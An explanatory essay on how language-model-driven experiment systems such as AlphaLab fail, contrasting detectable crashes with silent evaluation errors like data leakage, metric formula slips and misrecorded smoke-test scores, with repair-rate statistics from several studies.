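# Crashes and silent evaluation errors in experiment code written by language models

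## Two kinds of failure in automated experiments

Large language models now carry out whole series of machine-learning experiments, writing the code, running it, reading the score and choosing what to try next. Their code fails in two main ways. It can crash, for example when an experiment needs more memory than its graphics processor (GPU) has. The program then stops with an error message, so the system that launched it can detect the failure and try again with settings that need less memory. The code can also run to the end but report a misleadingly high score, for example because test data leaked into the model's training. That score is recorded as a success, and later experiments build on it.

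A *crash* is a failure that stops the program or leaves no result, so the system can detect it. An *evaluation error* is a fault in the code that splits the data, computes the score or records it. The program still finishes, but with a wrong score. Data leakage, for example, inflates the score by giving the model information, during training or prediction, that it would not have in real use.

In the failure analysis appended to their April paper *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the bank Morgan Stanley labelled crashes "self-healing" and evaluation errors "silent corruption". The paper describes AlphaLab, a system that runs such experiments by itself. These failures matter more as AI does a larger share of research. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the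 company's own AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, though none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

### How an AlphaLab campaign works

The user gives AlphaLab a dataset and a goal in ordinary language, and the system can do the rest. A single commercial language model, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tests, fills every role, with different instructions for each. Hogan and colleagues call one complete run a *campaign* and each model design or configuration the system tries an *experiment*. They capped campaigns at 50 experiments. A campaign took around 40 hours on four GPUs and cost $150 to $200 in language model fees.

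One of their tasks was to forecast traffic at 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The data record how busy the road was at each sensor every hour, and a model has to predict the next 24 hours. Its score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the forecasts and the true values, so lower is better. Repeating the value from a week earlier scores about 0.0287, and the best model from the Claude Opus 4.6 campaign reached 0.0214.

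The language model first writes the instructions and background notes for its own later roles. An Explorer agent then plots the data, runs statistical tests and searches the web for earlier work. In the traffic campaign, it found that the weekly pattern was stronger than the daily one and concluded that a model needs more than 192 hours of history. The later phases use its notes.

A Builder agent then writes the *evaluation harness*, the shared code that loads the data, splits it, computes the score and records the result. (Hogan and colleagues also use "harness" for AlphaLab as a whole.) A Critic agent with no memory of the Builder's work checks the code for leaks and metric mistakes, and a Tester agent writes and runs tests. For the traffic task, the Builder wrote one module that separates the history available to a forecasting model from the hours it must predict, another that computes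 the RMSE, and a main program that steps through seven test periods and saves the scores to a file. Other files held settings and simple baseline forecasts.

Hogan and colleagues built the harness once for each task and copied it into every run on that task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were therefore measured the same way, which makes their scores comparable, but a mistake in the harness would have affected both models' runs.

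The experiments start only after that. A Strategist agent proposes them and Worker agents carry them out, one task at a time. A Worker reads the Strategist's specification and the harness code, writes the model and its training code (typically 200 to 400 lines), and runs a *smoke test*, a short run on a little data that checks only whether the code works. In the traffic campaign, this test was ten forecasts in under a minute. The Dispatcher, an ordinary Python scheduling program that makes no calls to a language model, then sends the experiment to a GPU. When the job ends, a Worker reads the score from the results file and writes a short report on what happened and why.

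Two shared records connect the experiments. The *leaderboard* ranks them by score. The *playbook* is a written list of lessons that the Strategist updates as results come in and every Worker receives with its task. Workers have no other way to pass on what they learned. After 15 experiments in the GPT-5.2 traffic campaign, the Strategist proposed three new experiments that built on what had worked, cancelled four queued ones, and noted in the playbook that the TCN family of models was "not competitive". A TCN variant had scored 0.050, more than twice the error of the leading models. The Strategist would have taken the same steps if that score had been wrong. It spends nearly all its tool calls on reading the leaderboard, proposing experiments and updating the playbook, so it seldom looks at the code or raw output where a mistake might show.

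### Self-healing and silent corruption

Hogan and colleagues sort the failures in their campaigns into three tiers of severity. The most common are *programmatic errors*, which are runtime failures in the generated code. For example, a GPU runs out of memory, a new version of the PyTorch library has dropped a function that the code calls, an import fails, or a job on the computing cluster has a wrong path. They call these errors "self-healing" because AlphaLab sends a failed experiment back to a Worker, which reads the error log, changes the code and resubmits it. In one example, a model that read 672 hours of history in batches of 128 did not fit into the GPU's 80 gigabytes. The repair cut the batch size to 32 and added up the gradients from several batches before each update. An experiment gets two repair attempts before AlphaLab abandons it. The label "self-healing" somewhat overstates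 how well this works, since 55% of the experiments in one campaign still failed.

Hogan and colleagues define *evaluation errors*, the "silent corruption", as bugs in the evaluation framework that get past the Critic and the Tester. They judge these errors rarer but more dangerous, because when the metric is wrong, "the playbook fills with false knowledge, and errors compound silently". In a campaign on electricity data, several models scored suspiciously well, probably through leakage, and AlphaLab flagged the scores in its progress reports without removing them. In the remaining tier, *strategic failures*, the Strategist gets stuck in an unproductive loop or the playbook accumulates wrong lessons.

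The examples of silent corruption stretch the definition somewhat. The Critic caught one before any experiment ran, so it never got past the checks. Another was a record-keeping error in which some traffic experiments entered the score from their ten-forecast smoke test as if it came from the full evaluation of 6,034 forecasts. The broader definition is probably more useful, because a leaderboard score can be wrong even when the scoring code is correct.

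The claim that evaluation errors are rarer than programmatic errors also needs some care. Hogan and colleagues give failure rates for programmatic errors by task and by model. They give no rate for evaluation errors, only cases found in manual review, which leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

Inside AlphaLab, the difference between the two kinds of failure comes down to one field in the records, the experiment's status. A status of "failed" sends the experiment to repair. The same status feeds an alarm. AlphaLab looks at a window of recent experiments and calls in a Supervisor agent, whose job is to find a common cause, when

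failed experiments in the window ÷ all experiments in the window > 0.4.

The alarm would go off if five of the ten experiments in a window crashed, but not if all ten had leaked scores. Experiments with leaked scores finish normally, so they count as successes and lower the failure rate.

### Test oracles

Software testers call what is missing here a *test oracle*, a mechanism for verifying a system's output on specific inputs (*Retromorphic Testing*, 2023). *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, which is easy to check because the right answers are known. For most real programs, according to the review, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. Testers call this the oracle problem.

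*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines Oracle(*t*) as the result, pass or fail, that a test *t* ought to have on a given version of a program. Determining that result doesn't require a full specification of the program. A failing test is a true positive when Oracle(*t*) = fail. If we treat the run of an experiment as the test, a crash is a true positive, since the run fails and ought to fail. An evaluation error is a run that passes although Oracle(*t*) = fail, and it stays hidden until someone works out Oracle(*t*).

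Crashes can be detected without a check written for the particular experiment. The Python interpreter, the program that executes the code, stops at an operation it cannot perform and prints where and why. A program that hangs is also easy to detect, because the time limit runs out and no score appears. Testing researchers call this kind of check an *implicit oracle*. According to *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026), an implicit oracle requires no specification and scales to very large numbers of runs, but it can miss faults in what the output means. *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) similarly reports that implicit oracles work well and automatically, but only for limited categories of bugs.

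No such automatic check exists for a wrong score. To detect one, someone has to know what the right score would be, and experiments are usually run because nobody knows. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that this problem is worse in machine learning because many of the properties one would want to test are hard to specify formally and often require domain knowledge. For example, the best traffic model from the Claude Opus 4.6 campaign had an error 25% below that of the week-old forecast. A data leak that produced the same 25% reduction would look the same on the leaderboard.

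Even when testers don't know the exact answer, they can write *assertions*, conditions that a correct output must meet. The traffic harness asserts that the number of scored forecasts equals 6,034, which is 862 sensors times seven test periods. If the count is wrong, the program stops, which turns an evaluation error into a crash. The smoke tests must have bypassed this check, since scores based on ten forecasts reached the leaderboard. The assertion also can't detect leakage, because a leaked score can cover all 6,034 forecasts.

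AlphaLab had a much stronger oracle in another of its tasks, writing faster GPU code for standard mathematical operations. The harness compared each new piece of code's output with that of the original PyTorch version, which made a wrong output about as easy to detect as a crash. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* calls the general method *differential testing*, which means running two programs that should agree and treating any disagreement as a possible bug. Hogan and colleagues analysed 162 pieces of code and found that 17 were incorrect. They class these as programmatic errors, the self-healing tier, although most were wrong answers rather than crashes.

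The comparison is only as reliable as the harness that makes it, because the harness is the oracle for the experiments in a campaign. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, distinguishes bugs in the product, which cause a failing verdict, from bugs in the oracle, which cause a wrong verdict or none. In that project, a test runner silently skipped a test for which it had no expected result. *TinyMonOS* describes a false pass as the most dangerous output, "because the agent trusts it". No oracle caught any of the three defects at issue. The agent found two of them by noticing contradictions in the output, where a success message came directly after an error message. A leaked score usually leaves no such contradiction in the log.

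## How crashes are caught and repaired

When a program ends, it returns a number, the *exit status*, to the operating system. Zero means the program finished normally. If an error stops a Python program, the exit status is 1, which is enough to detect the crash. Python's error message, the *traceback*, also lists the calls that led to the error, which a language model can use when it tries to fix the code.

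### The repair loop

AlphaLab's Dispatcher checks the GPU jobs about every 30 seconds. If a job has failed, the Dispatcher gives the experiment to the next free Worker, ahead of finished experiments waiting for analysis and new ones waiting for code. Hogan and colleagues put repairs first because a failed run has already used GPU time and a fix can still produce a result. The Worker works out the cause from the error log, patches the code and resubmits the job. After two failed repairs, AlphaLab marks the experiment as permanently failed.

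The cause of a crash can be hard to find because it may not be visible in the code. In *CRANE-LLM*, Wang, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict crashes in 111 machine-learning notebooks before the code ran. In one notebook, a model trained on 58 features crashed when it received a test table with 53 columns. Both tables came from external files, so the code alone didn't show the mismatch, and GPT-5 predicted no crash. It answered correctly when it was also given a summary of the data in memory. Across all notebooks, such summaries raised the share of crashes that GPT-5 both predicted and explained correctly from 56.8% to 71.2%. An AlphaLab Worker has an easier task because it starts with an error message and can run commands to inspect the data.

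### The Supervisor

The repair loop treats every failed experiment separately, so if all the Workers misunderstand the same thing, they have to fix the same mistake in each new experiment. AlphaLab calls in the Supervisor to break this pattern when over 40% of recent experiments have failed. The Supervisor reads the logs and adds a note on the common cause to a file of background knowledge that every agent receives. It also records the change in version control, so a person can trace and undo it.

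This worked well in the GPU-code task. More than 45% of the first 15 experiments failed because the Workers had assumed that the harness would pass inputs to a Python function by position, but it passed them by name. The Supervisor added a note explaining this, and the error rate fell to under 10% within three experiments. Hogan and colleagues don't say how many experiments the lower figure covers, but such a fast drop suggests that this one misunderstanding had caused most of the failures.

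The Supervisor had less success in GPT-5.2's campaign on electricity data, where over 55% of experiments were failing. It traced failures to two features that PyTorch 2.9.1 had removed and a progress bar that crashed when the cluster signaled a job to stop. The Supervisor documented all three causes, and later experiments avoided them. The campaign's overall failure rate stayed at 55%, because other experiments ran out of memory or failed to import a library. Sending a note to every agent can remove a shared cause of failure, but it does little when failures have many different causes.

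### The share left unrepaired

A simple formula estimates how many crashes a repair loop leaves behind. Suppose that a share *c* of experiments crash on their first run, and that each repair attempt succeeds with probability *r*. The first attempt leaves a share *c*(1 − *r*) still broken. The second fixes a share *r* of those and leaves *c*(1 − *r*)². After *k* attempts, the share left unrepaired is

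*c*(1 − *r*)^*k*.

If 40% of experiments crash, each repair attempt works 60% of the time and the limit is two attempts, then 6.4% of experiments would be lost (0.4 × 0.4²), or about three in a campaign of 50. With only one attempt, 16% would be lost, or eight experiments.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that a second repair is as likely to work as the first. This is usually too optimistic, because a crash that survives one repair is probably a hard one. If a Worker can always fix 60% of crashes but can never fix the other 40%, which share a cause such as a library it cannot install, then the second attempt never succeeds. The share left unrepaired is 40%, two and a half times the formula's answer of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

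The same reasoning works for less extreme cases. If each crash has its own fixed chance of repair, and these chances have mean *r* and variance *v*, the share left after two attempts is

*c*[(1 − *r*)² + *v*].

Any variation between crashes therefore makes the outcome worse than the simple formula predicts. In the extreme example, *v* is 0.24.

A shared cause can also make many experiments fail together. Another of AlphaLab's tasks was to train a small language model from scratch in 20 minutes. Late in GPT-5.2's campaign, a Worker fixing one experiment introduced an indentation error into the shared harness, and every later experiment failed at launch. Repairing those experiments' own code could not have helped. The Supervisor eventually corrected the error, but by then the campaign had used up its budget.

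Measurements of repeated repair show the same departure from the formula. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven language models the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. When a program failed its tests, the model saw the error and could try again, up to four times. Adding up the seven models' results, 229 first attempts failed:

| Repair round | Programs still failing | Fixed in this round | Repair rate |
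|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

If each round had fixed 34% of the remaining failures, about 43 programs would still have been failing after four rounds, but 110 were. Some of the decline in the repair rate comes from mixing strong and weak models, since the weak ones account for more of the remaining failures. But the rate also fell within single models. Llama 3.3 70B fixed 11 of its 28 failures in the first round and only 2 of the remaining 17 in the second.

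Additional information can help a model repair programs when further attempts alone don't. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026) reports on 113 physics programs that failed at first. Given only the error messages, the model had repaired 38.1% of them after one round and 59.3% after five. If every round had repaired the same share of the remaining failures as the first, the total would have reached 91%. When the system also retrieved stored knowledge about errors, the figures rose to 46.0% and 77.9%. The Supervisor's notes similarly supply information, which is probably a better use of effort than raising AlphaLab's limit of two attempts, since Arimbur found that the first two rounds already brought 76% to 95% of the total gain.

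### Repair rates by type of error

*r* depends heavily on the kind of error. On HumanEval, Arimbur's models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives the wrong answer. On a second benchmark with shorter problems, models repaired about 63% of failed assertions. A name error's message includes the missing name, which helps the model locate the mistake, while a failed assertion shows only that the output is wrong. All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better, but the order of difficulty seems likely to hold.

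Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar pattern on 32 programming puzzles that four models had often failed. They used a lenient standard, counting an error as fixed if the next attempt passed more tests. The models fixed 24 of 29 runtime errors in Python (83%) but only 192 of 572 wrong answers (34%). In Java, they fixed only 4 of 17 runtime errors, although these numbers are small.

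Some crashes are easy to detect but hard to repair. The models in Zhang and Kothari's study fixed only 22 of 118 failures (19%) in which a Python program exceeded its time limit, because the program usually needed a different algorithm. On one puzzle, all ten programs written by the model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit, even though each passed more than 99% of the tests.

Repairing wrong answers in these studies also depended on a test oracle. The puzzle website showed the model the input that had failed and the correct output. An experiment whose score is affected by data leakage gets no such feedback, so the repair loop never starts and the repair rate is effectively zero.

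Removing an error message is also easier than making a program correct. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had failed to compile or had crashed. They counted an error as fixed only if the new program passed all its tests, and as partially fixed if the error disappeared but tests still failed. Feedback fixed only 5.3% of undeclared-variable errors, the closest equivalent of Python's name errors, and only 12% to 15% of the compilation errors that models handled best. Most of the models were small and the problems came from programming contests, which may explain much of why these rates are lower than Arimbur's 77%.

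One reason for such low figures is that a program can contain several mistakes, and the first one hides the others. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tested models on translating code between programming languages, notes that a program may still crash or give wrong output after its compilation error is fixed. In *QuanBench+* (2026), a benchmark for quantum-computing code, wrong answers made up 53.4% of the failures that remained after up to five repairs, and logic errors another 22.0%. The tests in these benchmarks catch such programs, but in an experiment without such tests, the repair loop counts a program as a success once it stops crashing.

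*SAGE-Loop* (Gu, Yu and Wen, 2026), a study of machine-learning code, is the closest comparison to AlphaLab. It collected 125 failures from automatically written prediction pipelines and, like AlphaLab, allowed two attempts at recovery. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and counted a recovery when the new code ran and passed the checks at the stage that had failed. A detailed diagnosis of the error led to recovery in 74.4% of cases, compared with 64.0% for a generic message that the code had failed. Discarding the code and rewriting it from the original instructions had the highest recovery rate, 82.4%, although its lead over repair with a detailed diagnosis could be due to chance.

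In a second test, Gu and colleagues checked whether the recovered code performed well. They allowed one repair attempt for each of 240 failures and compared the results on held-out data with those of a simple reference model. To qualify, a pipeline had to perform at least nearly as well as the reference.

| Method | Ran again | Also met the quality standard |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with a generic message | 99 | 82 |
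| Repair with a detailed diagnosis | 113 | 87 |
| Writing the code again | 124 | 108 |

The detailed diagnosis got 14 more pipelines running than the generic message, but only five more met the standard. Of the 113 pipelines that ran again after a diagnosis, 26 did not meet it. Starting again was clearly better here, with 21 more successes than diagnostic repair, though 14 of those came from one dataset on crime rates. For a system like AlphaLab, it might make sense to patch the code first and use the second attempt to rewrite it from the Strategist's specification, since a fresh version is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

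### AlphaLab's failure rates

Hogan and colleagues report failure rates for whole campaigns. These rates count experiments that ended without a valid result, so they are closer to the share left after repair than to *c*. They don't report how many experiments crashed on their first run or how many repairs succeeded, so the paper gives no direct measure of how well the repair loop works.

The failure rates also seem to treat cancelled experiments differently for different models. In the language-model training task, Hogan and colleagues report that 17 of 45 experiments failed for GPT-5.2 (38%) and 1 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.6 (3%). Elsewhere, the paper lists 28 of GPT-5.2's 45 experiments as having valid scores, 12 as cancelled and 5 as having scores so poor that training must have failed. The 17 failures therefore appear to be the 12 cancelled experiments plus the 5 failed ones. Opus ran a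 campaign of 50 experiments, of which 14 were cancelled, so its rate seems to exclude the cancelled ones.

If we leave out cancelled experiments for both models, GPT-5.2's failure rate falls to 5 of 33, or 15%. If we count them as failures for both, Opus's rate rises to at least 14 of 50, or 28%. GPT-5.2 looks less reliable either way, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 38% and 3%. It is unclear how many of the cancelled experiments were failures. The Strategist cancels queued experiments that no longer look promising, which is not a failure. But AlphaLab's project board has a column for cancelled experiments and none for failed ones, so some of the 12 may have been crashes that the system stopped trying to fix.

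Hogan and colleagues also explain the 38% inconsistently. They attribute it to changes in PyTorch in the main text, but in the failure analysis they attribute it largely to bugs in the harness and to torch.compile, a PyTorch function that converts a model into faster code. Opus used the same version of PyTorch, so those changes alone can't explain the difference between the models.

In the GPU-code task, most of the failures were wrong answers rather than crashes. Some of the code mishandled operations that select or scatter parts of an array, and its output differed from PyTorch's by more than the permitted amount. Without that comparison, the code would have run normally and received a speed score. The agents could treat these mistakes like crashes, and the playbook soon warned against attempting such operations. This suggests that whether a test oracle exists matters more than whether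 the program stops.

### The cost of an unrepaired crash

An unrepaired crash wastes part of the budget. An average AlphaLab experiment costs $3 to $4 in language model fees, plus GPU time. At a failure rate of 55%, more than half of a campaign's experiments produce nothing useful. But a crashed experiment has no score, so it doesn't distort the leaderboard's ranking.

A search can find a good model even when most of its experiments fail. In the campaign that Hogan and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet ran 76 experiments on the language-model training task, and only 27 produced valid scores. The other 49 crashed within seconds or trained so badly that their scores were useless. This 64% failure rate is higher than the 55% that the paper reports as the highest of any campaign. Sonnet's best model still scored 0.869 bits per byte, a measure of text prediction where lower is better.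 GPT-5.2's best, from 28 valid experiments, scored 0.970.

A crash usually adds no false result, but there are exceptions. Wang and colleagues describe one in notebooks, where variables stay in memory after an error. For example, a block of code updates a model's weights and then crashes during validation. If the developer fixes the bug and reruns only that block, the weights are updated a second time without any warning. AlphaLab largely avoids this because it runs each experiment as a separate job. However, its instructions tell Workers to save partial results when a run fails. If a Worker later mistook those for complete results, the crash would lead to an evaluation error.

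A crash can also mislead the Strategist about an idea. After torch.compile failed repeatedly because it conflicted with the way the models stored position information, GPT-5.2's playbook advised against using it by default. This was sensible advice for the remaining experiments, but the crashes were little evidence of how well compiled models would have performed. The failed runs and their logs remain on record, so a person can check why the Strategist abandoned the idea. A repair that gets the program running by damaging the experiment is more dangerous, because the result looks like any other success.

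## How a wrong score passes unnoticed

Before an experiment reaches the leaderboard, code has to split the data, prepare the model's inputs, compute the metric and record the result. In some tasks, it also compares the model's output with a reference. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the exit status at zero, in which case the repair loop never starts.

### The data split

To score a model fairly, the evaluation code keeps some data out of training and tests the model only on that data. In the simplest form of data leakage, test data get into training, and the model can score well by remembering them.

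A large example comes from Parameter Golf, a competition that OpenAI launched in March 2026. Entrants had ten minutes on eight GPUs to train the best language model they could fit into 16 million bytes. Most mentioned using AI coding agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The score measured how well a model predicted 50,000 web documents that it was not supposed to train on. But many entrants had copied a data-preparation script that by default held out only the first 10,000, so their training data included the other 40,000, as a participant explains in *Parameter Golf*.

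A run's output showed no sign of the mistake. Training finished on time, and the scoring code tested every model on the right 50,000 documents. An audit attached to one of the clean entries, H1cSuNtDr4C0n3S's *Record* (2026), found identical copies of the script and no entry that overrode the default.

The best leaked score was 1.043 bits per byte (lower is better), while the best clean entry at that point had 1.0576. The difference is just over 1%, and some of it may have been real improvement. The effect of the leak was probably small because the leaked documents would make up only about 0.5% of the roughly 8.2 million training documents in the correctly prepared dataset. The participants found 1.043 implausible because they had spent weeks working towards 1.0576, but someone new to the task would have had little reason to doubt it.

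A leak can also have a much bigger effect. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested leaks in models that look for security flaws in code. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as more test data was added. These models went through their training data ten times, which makes it easier to memorise answers.

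A version of this mistake occurs in time series forecasting, where code usually cuts a long series into short, overlapping windows. Suppose each window has three hours of input and one hour to predict, so the first window covers hours 1 to 4 and the second covers hours 2 to 5. If the code makes the windows before dividing the data into training and test sets, the first window may end up in the test set and the second in the training set. The training data then contain hour 4, which is the answer to the test. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared this order with splitting the data first, using a common type of neural network. It found that making the windows first made the errors look smaller than they were, particularly for forecasts further ahead.

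### Features

Even with a correct split, information can leak through the *features*, the inputs that the code calculates for the model. Suppose a model has to forecast electricity demand one hour ahead. Demand is 50 at 1 pm, 52 at 2 pm and 72 at 3 pm, and the model makes its 3 pm forecast at 2 pm. To smooth out noise, a Worker adds a feature for the average of the last three hours, but its code includes 3 pm in the average. The feature is then (50 + 52 + 72) / 3 = 58. The model also knows the first two values, so it can work out the third:

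3 × 58 − 50 − 52 = 72.

The forecast is perfect, but in real use nobody could calculate this feature at 2 pm, because it depends on the 3 pm demand, which is still unknown. Repeating the 2 pm value as the forecast would have given an error of 20. The correct code moves the averaging window back by one hour. This may change only one line, and both versions run normally.

Whether a feature leaks also depends on how far ahead the model has to forecast. "Demand one hour earlier" is a legitimate input for a forecast one hour ahead. But if the model has to forecast the whole next day at midnight, the same feature leaks future demand for every hour after the first.

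GPT-5.2's electricity campaign in AlphaLab probably had a leak of this kind. An ensemble of several models' forecasts had an RMSE of 21.82, and a model built with the LightGBM library had one of 89.19. Hogan and colleagues consider both figures suspiciously low and suspect the features are the cause, but they don't identify the faulty code.

AlphaLab's Reporter agent, which writes a progress report after every 15 analysed experiments, flagged these scores, but they stayed in the ranking. It could flag them only because they were so low. If a leak had cut the error by 5%, the result would probably have looked like a real improvement.

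Some entrants in Parameter Golf made a similar mistake with text. Language models predict text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. These entrants added a table of which tokens tend to follow each other and used it to adjust the model's predictions. To decide when to use the table, their code checked whether the next token continued the current word, which meant reading the token the model had to predict. *Parameter Golf*, written by a participant, compares this to filling in every answer on an exam, then using the answer key to erase the wrong ones. A later entry removed the faulty parts and kept the rest, which stayed in use until the end of the competition.

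### The metric

AlphaLab's language-model training task shows how a small slip in a formula can produce a believable score. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, in units called nats. Average loss per token is not comparable between models that cut text into tokens of different lengths, since a longer token is harder to predict. AlphaLab therefore converts the loss to bits per byte:

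bits per byte = loss in nats × log₂(*e*) / bytes per token.

The factor log₂(*e*), about 1.443, turns nats into bits. The division spreads the cost of a token over the bytes of text it covers. In the best model from the Claude Opus 4.6 campaign, a token covered about 5.38 bytes on average. If such a model had a loss of 2.80 nats, leaving out either step would have very different effects:

| Calculation | Score | How it would look |
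|---|---|---|
| 2.80 × 1.443 / 5.38 (correct) | 0.751 | Slightly better than the campaign's real best, 0.758 |
| 2.80 / 5.38 (no conversion to bits) | 0.520 | A spectacular record |
| 2.80 × 1.443 (no division by bytes) | 4.04 | A failed training run |

Omitting the conversion to bits reduces every score to 69% of its true value. If all experiments in a campaign share this mistake, their ranking is still right, and only comparisons with outside results are wrong. If one Worker makes it in one experiment, that experiment ranks first.

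The effect of the missing division, by contrast, depends on the number of bytes per token. GPT-5.2's best model used single bytes as tokens, so the code would have divided by 1, and leaving that step out would have changed nothing. For the Opus model, the same omission would have multiplied the score by 5.38, to 4.04. Hogan and colleagues treat scores above 3.0 as training failures, so they would probably have counted a very good model as a failure.

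GPT-5.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that Hogan and colleagues also tried on this task, never got the conversion right. Its 33 experiments produced scores ranging from zero to infinity. A score of zero would mean that a model predicted every byte with complete certainty. The Strategist worked out what was wrong and wrote it in the playbook only after the campaign had used up its budget. An appendix gives that budget as 50 experiments, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 33. The campaign cost about $40 in language model fees and yielded no valid result.

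This is a little surprising, because Hogan and colleagues copied the same harness into every run on a task, and other models got sensible scores with it. The mistake was probably in code that GPT-5.1-mini's Workers wrote themselves. For example, a Worker that changes how text is split into tokens also has to calculate the new number of bytes per token.

This evaluation error was visible to anyone who looked at the leaderboard, which showed impossible numbers. But a program that outputs zero or infinity can still finish normally, in which case AlphaLab would not count it as failed or send it for repair. So even after an evaluation error is detected, some part of the system still has to stop the campaign or change the code.

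A wrong number in a table of token lengths is hard to spot. One Parameter Golf entry, which used a set of tokens called Scylla, reported 0.9485 bits per byte when comparable entries had about 1.11. Its table listed 27 tokens as three bytes long, although each stood for a single byte. This inflated the byte count and lowered the score. In *Non-record*, the participant andrewbaggio1 reran the entry's training code with a corrected table and got 1.1289. The average loss per token was almost the same in both runs, 1.928 and 1.916 nats, so the models were about equally good at predicting tokens. Calculated from these losses and the scores, the average token length was 2.93 bytes in the first run and 2.45 in the second.

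The rerun also prepared the test text afresh, so the bad table may not account for the whole difference. andrewbaggio1 attributes 0.133 of the 0.180 gap to byte counting, but elsewhere estimates that the 27 tokens improved the score by only about 4%. *Scylla* accepts that the criticism of the token set's byte counts was correct.

Another group of entrants claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0 by combining a language model with a classical compression method called PPM-D. PPM-D works on bytes, so they had to turn the model's token probabilities into byte probabilities. For a token of *n* bytes with probability *p*, they gave each byte *p*^(1/*n*). Suppose there are four possible two-byte tokens, each with a probability of 0.25 and a different first byte. Each first byte then gets a probability of √0.25 = 0.5, and the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. The scoring formula is valid only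 if they add up to 1, so the claimed scores were meaningless. With the correct conversion, PPM-D brought no improvement.

A search can rank a solution first because a bug gave it an impossibly good score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in which mismatched label types produced a perfect loss of 0.0. The search, run at Meta, looked for the lowest loss, so it ranked this solution first.

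### Comparison with a reference

In AlphaLab's GPU-code task, the harness could not demand an exact match with PyTorch's output. Since computers round decimal numbers, even correct outputs may differ slightly, so the harness used a function that allows small differences. PyTorch's *torch.allclose* takes two outputs, *input* and *other*, and accepts them if every pair of elements satisfies

|*input* − *other*| ≤ *atol* + *rtol* × |*other*|.

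Here *atol* is a fixed tolerance, which AlphaLab set to 0.001, and *rtol* is a tolerance relative to the magnitude of the second argument, 0.00001 by default. The reference should go second so that the relative tolerance scales with the correct value.

According to Hogan and colleagues, the first version of AlphaLab's harness used the new code's own output as the reference, which made the check "trivially permissive". The Critic found the bug before any experiments ran. If it hadn't, the 17 incorrect pieces of code that the harness later rejected could have passed. The leaderboard would then have ranked them by speed, and a program that skipped the calculation would have ranked first.

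However, swapping the two arguments can't have this effect by itself. The left side of the formula is the same in either order, and only the relative tolerance term changes. Suppose the correct value is 100 and the new code returns 101. The permitted difference is 0.001 + 0.00001 × 100 = 0.002 in the right order and 0.00201 in the wrong order. The actual difference is 1, so the check rejects the output either way.

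This holds for any values. Let *d* be the difference between the new output and the correct value, and let *T* be the tolerance in the right order. The new output can be larger than the correct value by at most *d*, so swapping the arguments raises the tolerance by at most *rtol* × *d*. A wrong output can then pass only if

*d* ≤ *T* + *rtol* × *d*, which means *d* ≤ *T* / (1 − *rtol*).

With the default *rtol*, the swap increases the largest permitted error by about 0.001%.

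The harness must therefore have had another problem that Hogan and colleagues don't describe. It may have passed the new output as both arguments, which would compare the output with itself and let any finite result pass. Or *rtol* may have been far too large. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, an *rtol* of 0.5 makes 4 and 6 count as close, in either order. If the swap was the only mistake, the bug was almost harmless and "trivially permissive" is an exaggeration.

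### Recording the score

A correctly calculated score can still end up in the wrong place, as the ten-forecast smoke-test scores did on the traffic leaderboard. In a made-up example, a model has a typical error of 0.01 on quiet roads and 0.03 on busy ones, and half of the forecasts are for each. Its RMSE over the full test is √((0.01² + 0.03²) / 2) = 0.022, which is close to the real leaders. If the smoke test includes eight quiet roads and two busy ones, the RMSE is 0.016, which would top the leaderboard by a wide margin. With two quiet roads and eight busy ones, it is 0.027. All three figures are accurate, but each measures error on a different mix of roads.

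The same mix-up happened in GPT-5.2's language-model training campaign, but it pushed scores in the other direction. The smoke tests scored about 8.0 bits per byte, and the full runs scored between 0.98 and 1.21. A byte has 256 possible values, so a model that gives each value equal probability scores log₂(256) = 8. The smoke tests had therefore measured models that had learned almost nothing, and some promising designs may have looked hopeless. The Strategist noticed the problem and put a "metric integrity warning" in the playbook. The problem was easier to see here than in the traffic task, where a score from ten forecasts can look like any other score.

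AlphaLab reports two different best scores for GPT-5.2 on the traffic task, possibly because of a recording error. The paper's tables give the best RMSE from the GPT-5.2 campaign as 0.02204, slightly worse than Opus's 0.02142. But a passage about the playbook gives GPT-5.2's score as 0.01837 "in the full evaluation", after a step that corrected the forecasts separately for each hour ahead. If that figure is right, GPT-5.2's error was 14% lower than Opus's. The figure could also come from data leakage or a recording error, in which case Hogan and colleagues were right to leave it out of the tables. The paper doesn't mention the conflict, so readers can't tell which model did better.

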